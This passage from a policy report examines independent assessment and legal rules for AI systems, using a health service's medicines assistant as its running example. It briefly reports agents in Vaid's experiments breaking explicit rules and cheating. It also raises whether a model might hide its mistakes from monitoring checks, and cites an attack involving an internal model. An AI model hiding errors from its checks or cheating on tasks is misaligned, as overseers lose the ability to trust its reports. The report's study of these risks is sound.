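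The restrictions matter more for some tasks than others. Transluce can probably judge a set of tests without reading staff messages. But an assessor who wants to know whether managers ignore warnings needs to hear from people the managers did not choose. The health service should therefore let its pharmacists contact the assessor directly and in confidence.

### Capture, and the case for being inside

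Critics fear that evaluators who work inside a company will come to depend on it or share its outlook. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have no power to remove their supervisors.

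Money raises the same concern more directly. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, but that neither source exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Other ways of funding the work are possible, since METR avoids taking fees from the companies it assesses and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

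Defenders of embedding reply that an evaluator who stays outside can't see where the worst problems start. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the incident supports its point, because the main model in the attack was an internal one that customers would never have encountered. OpenAI later shut that model down.

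Outside evaluators need enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Companies have given evaluators more access in the past year, but they still decide who gets it and for how long. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, someone other than the company would have to pay the evaluator at AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3), and governments would probably be involved at AAL-4.

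Brundage and colleagues also accept that the pool of experts is small, and that many of them own shares in the companies they would assess. A long ban on those companies' recent employees could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead. More access will not help much if nobody knows which tests to run, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence.

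### What a hospital can learn from an assessment of its supplier

Even a rigorous assessment of an AI company leaves most of a customer's questions open. The four pilots at OpenAI mainly concern how models behave in training and in internal use, and none of them looks at how a parent reads a label. For the health service, an assessment of the supplier could help with some questions and not with others:

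| Question | What an assessment of the supplier could show |
|---|---|
| Does the supplier follow its own release procedure? | A good deal, if the assessor checked actual decisions (AAL-2 or above) |
| Are customers using the version that the assessor tested? | An answer for the versions the assessor covered, from AAL-2 upwards |
| Might the model hide its mistakes from the checks around it? | Some evidence, which matters more if the service gives the model more power to act |
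| Does the model drop conditions when it rewrites an entry on blood thinners? | Very little, unless the assessor tested that kind of task |
| Do parents mention the strength of the syrup, and does a pharmacist take over in time? | Nothing |

The service will have to commission its own assessment for the last two rows. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for deployed systems of this kind. An assessor first fills in a table showing who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews each group, including users and people the system affects, and grades the organisation's practices against written criteria. The procedure also provides a report template, which includes recommendations for improvement.

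This procedure suits the medicines assistant better than an assessment designed for a leading AI company would. The table of responsibilities might show that nobody has to read the supplier's notices about new versions. Parents might mention the unlabelled spoon or the discarded box in interviews. The assessor also examines data and test results, and so doesn't have to rely on what people say about their own work.

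There is still little evidence that the procedure works. The research team tried it on two systems, a program that labels documents at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed experts. It found the procedure usable in both organisations and good at identifying problems specific to each system. But the team designed the procedure and so knows it better than other assessors would, and two trials can't show whether those assessors would find the same problems. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They also note that about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

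The service would need stricter rules on who counts as an outsider and on how it handles assessors' advice. Kim and colleagues define a "third party" as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include staff from another department of the same health service. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such internal auditors independent enough, and the service shouldn't either. An assessor who recommends a new dose check in March and grades it in September is also partly grading their own idea. Financial auditors face strict limits on consulting for this reason. The service could accept the recommendations and have a different assessor examine the result.

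An interview-based procedure also can't confirm a rate of one seriously harmful answer in 100,000. The assessor could instead check the evidence behind that figure by re-marking a sample of the test answers, including some that the service's pharmacists had passed. The assessor could also add answers with serious errors to the pharmacists' next batch to see whether they catch them. The best time for this is before launch, while the design is easy to change. A second visit, before the service expands beyond 1,000 answers a day, would let the assessor work with questions from real parents.

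## Meeting the legal requirements on models and on systems

So far the health service has been free to decide whether to bring in an assessor. Whether a law removes that choice depends on what the law regulates. Some legal duties apply to a trained model, some to a finished system or one use of it, and some to a company.

| Law or pledge | Who or what it covers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model and its developer | None required before release, though the European Commission can test the model |
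| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | A system with a listed purpose | Required for some products and some biometric systems |
| EU medical-device law | A product with a medical purpose | Required for most software that informs treatment |
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train the most powerful models | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same kind of company | An audit every year |
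| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors | Nobody has to hire one |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | Promised, with no penalty for failing |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' own uses of AI | A reviewer from inside the agency |

### General-purpose models and high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, like the language model in the medicines assistant. Since August 2025, developers releasing such a model have had to document how it works, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Extra duties apply to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test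 for large-scale risks, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on what customers use the model for.

Whether the rules for high-risk systems apply depends on a system's purpose. A system can be high-risk because it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment.

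The provider is whoever puts a system on the market or into service under their own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must keep logs, make human oversight possible, achieve suitable accuracy and manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The deployer is whoever uses the system, and they must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The health service built the assistant and runs it, so it would have both sets of duties.

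These rules should have started in August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
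| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for public authorities' systems that were already in use when the rules started |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the health service launches its assistant in 2027 and the assistant counts as a medical device, the service could have until August 2030 to comply. A significant design change after August 2028, which might well include a switch to a new model, would end that grace period early.

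### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before launching a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases the provider must involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for such work.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve notified bodies, and a provider of such a system can choose to do without one if it fully applies the official standards. A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists its use. It must record its reasons and register the system, but no outsider has to agree before launch. A company that makes a program for ranking job applicants can therefore sell it across Europe without an independent assessment.

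For products in Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies official standards. For an AI product, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product.

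The amendments also changed which authority supervises a system. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If the company obstructs an inspection, the AI Office can impose penalty payments for each day of delay. The health service bought its model from an outside company, so a national authority would supervise the assistant. Each country also decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

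### When a language-model product is a medical device

The assistant is a medical device in the EU if its intended purpose is medical, and the health service writes the description of that purpose. A website that only reproduces leaflets would normally fall outside the definition. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about prescribing software that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The assistant does something very similar when it works out a dose from a child's age and the strength of her syrup, and so does the dose check, although it contains no language model.

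Calling the assistant "general information" would not necessarily help, because regulators also look at a product's instructions and publicity. The service could hardly deny that it gives individual advice while inviting parents to ask about their own children.

Under the current device rules, software that informs decisions about treatment usually needs assessment by a notified body. The assistant would then also be high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes that question as settled since the EU's lawmakers agreed on the amendments in May 2026. The assistant's queue might also count as emergency patient triage, a use listed in Annex III, but even then the service would follow only the device procedure.

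Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects a single assessment to cover both laws but warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act. The amendments let existing device assessors do the work for now if they apply for designation by 28 January 2028. If many of them miss that deadline, the service could be legally required to use an assessor but unable to find one.

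The law may change again. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Manufacturers would have fewer overlapping rules to follow. But device law was not written for language models, so the protection for patients would depend on how much of the AI Act the device rules incorporated.

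Device makers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, including events that might have led to serious harm but did not. One double dose of paracetamol would probably not qualify if the child was healthy, but a log showing that the assistant had recommended that dose four times a day might qualify.

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that supports health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and it does not cover software for patients or parents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could therefore regulate an American version of the assistant, although it chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, so that each update does not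 need a new application. This works for changes that the manufacturer controls, but a health service could not write such a plan for updates that its supplier makes without notice.

### California's rules for companies and auditors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates companies that train the most powerful models. Since January 2026, the largest of these companies have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

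The law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an assistant gave one child a dangerous dose, the harm would be far below that threshold, and the developer would normally have nothing to report.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts AI companies to design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. That evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later. The report supports this approach but also calls for a stronger assessment system and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI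 and the state office that receives the incident reports.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires anyone to have an audit. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028 and decide by then how to suspend organisations that fail to meet them. An applicant must show its competence and propose the benchmarks and methods it will use. It can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The state does not endorse the AI systems or models that a designated organisation has examined.

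AB 1405 regulates auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody can offer or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines this as an audit of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The agency can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

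Lawmakers weakened both bills. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law's ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had the state write safety standards for verifiers to apply. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of that provision but still objected that a single-state verification scheme was premature.

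Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers of the most powerful models to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

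### The White House accord

At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess those controls, and set up a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

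The accord had no dates until December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

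A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already use outside evaluators, but it is unclear whether those arrangements count under the accord.

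### For and against compulsory verification

A company that judges its own safety has a conflict of interest. Outside assessors reduce that conflict and bring different expertise, as the Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*. Making assessment compulsory also removes the disadvantage that careful companies face when audits are voluntary, because they pay for audits and delay their products while careless rivals do neither.

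The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the new state laws, compares AI audits with financial ones, where an accounting firm risks its reputation on every set of accounts it approves. Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, had a great reputation to lose and worked under detailed accounting rules, so the comparison is less reassuring than the group intends.

AI auditors have much less guidance to work from. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. California dropped its plan to write safety standards, so for now each verifier proposes its own methods, and a verifier with undemanding methods might attract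 more clients.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that compulsory audits would also cost a leading AI company at least several hundred thousand dollars. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small company that sells software to clinics might abandon its product. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations reported in *AB 1405* (2025) that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme could cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

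The most serious objection is that a certificate could protect a careless company from the people it harms. Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified AI product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

Suppose a shortcut saves a developer $2 million but causes $5 million in injuries. If the victims would win 60% of the time, the developer can expect to pay $3 million and is better off being careful. If a certificate from an audit reduces their chances to 20%, the developer can expect to pay $1 million and is better off taking the shortcut. The audit would then make the product less safe, unless it was good enough to catch the shortcut.

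Supporters of legal protection can reply that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits. The final law gives them little reason. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A court can consider what the auditor examined, so a company that chose an easy audit benefits less. This is a better rule than a presumption, even if fewer companies volunteer. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, which would remove the need to attract volunteers.

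The arguments for requiring audits by law are strongest where the law also specifies what the auditor examines, what access it gets and what it publishes. Medical-device law comes closest to doing this. Without such terms, compulsory audits can have little effect, as seems to have happened with New York City's audits of hiring tools.

### Government agencies' own uses

M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, regulates how federal agencies use AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that many health care uses are high-impact. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop the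 use, though a senior official can grant a waiver.

The memorandum suits buyers like the health service because it does not assume access to the model. An agency that cannot examine a supplier's model can test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. The independent reviewer must not have worked on the system but can be a colleague from the same agency. Brundage and colleagues would not consider such a reviewer independent enough.

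Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on how the agency describes it. On the day of the accord, Trump also unveiled a government chatbot at America.gov, and officials suggested that people could soon use it to apply for their first passport. The chatbot might not be high-impact if it only explained the passport rules, but it probably would be if its output decided whether an application went ahead. The medicines assistant is similarly ambiguous, because the parent makes the final decision but usually has little besides the assistant's answer to base it on.

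### Regulating the instructions

Governments can also try to control a model's behaviour through its standing instructions, which are short, readable and easy to change. A July 2025 executive order on political bias in language models bought by federal agencies let suppliers meet a transparency requirement by disclosing these instructions, among other documents. In December 2025, the budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 how to put the order's principles into their contracts.

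Instructions affect a model's behaviour, but an inspector who approves their wording learns little about what the model will do. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, which its developer, xAI, traced to instructions that included not being afraid to offend people. Few readers of that line would have predicted the result. In Vaid's experiments, most agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and one harmless-looking sentence made cheating far more common.

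A law requiring the medicines assistant's instructions to include "hand over every overdose to a person" would achieve little. The service could comply even if the model failed to recognise that "half the strip is gone" describes an overdose. A regulator would do better to require a result, for example that 99 out of 100 staged overdose messages reach a pharmacist within five minutes. Instructions are still worth keeping on file, because they show investigators what the service's operators intended and when that changed.

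### Answering for a chatbot in court

Ordinary law still applies when no AI law does. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's site stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

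In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

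The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. But its reasoning would make it hard for the health service to blame the model or rely on a line under each reply advising people to read the label. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it, because the customer had dealt only with the airline.

New EU rules on product liability could extend responsibility to suppliers. They treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. The rules cover products supplied as part of a commercial activity, so they may not apply to a free public website, even if they apply to the company that sold its operator the model.

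### Who has to act when the assistant fails

Suppose the health service is in an EU country, one company developed the model and another supplies access to it. This is roughly how the duties would fall once all the high-risk rules apply, if the assistant counts as a medical device:

| What goes wrong | Developer and supplier | Health service | What no AI rule settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone plan a biological attack | The developer must test for this and reduce the risk, if the model is among the most powerful | Little, beyond its own security | How much risk may remain |
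| A new version writes "two teaspoons" and the dose check misses it | The developer must keep its documentation for customers up to date | It must reassess the device after a significant change | How long in advance the supplier must give notice |
| A father leaves out the strength of the syrup | Nothing specific | It must allow for foreseeable misuse | How many parents it must watch in tests |
| A pharmacist reaches a suspected overdose after four hours | Nothing | It must provide competent oversight | How many flags one pharmacist can review |
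| The approved list contains a wrong dose | Nothing | It is responsible, as it would be for a printed leaflet | Very little, since the error is not about AI |

The amended AI Act helps with the second row. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The Act also normally requires a company to help anyone who turns its finished AI system into a high-risk one, unless the company clearly ruled out such a change beforehand. A supplier can avoid this second duty by putting "not for medical use" in its terms, so the health service should look for those words before it builds anything.

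The largest gap is temporary. If the health service launches in 2027, device law and ordinary negligence law will apply from the first day, but the AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply until 2030. If regulators decide that the assistant is neither a medical device nor one of the uses in Annex III, those duties will never apply. The service would then have to tell parents that they are talking to a machine and mark its text as AI-generated, but the Act would not require the service to find out whether parents mention the strength of the syrup.

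The service can close some of these gaps with a contract that requires a fixed version of the model, 60 days' notice of any change, access for the service's assessor and prompt warnings about faults that other customers have found. A large public buyer may get those terms, but a small clinic that buys the same model online will probably have to accept whatever the supplier offers.
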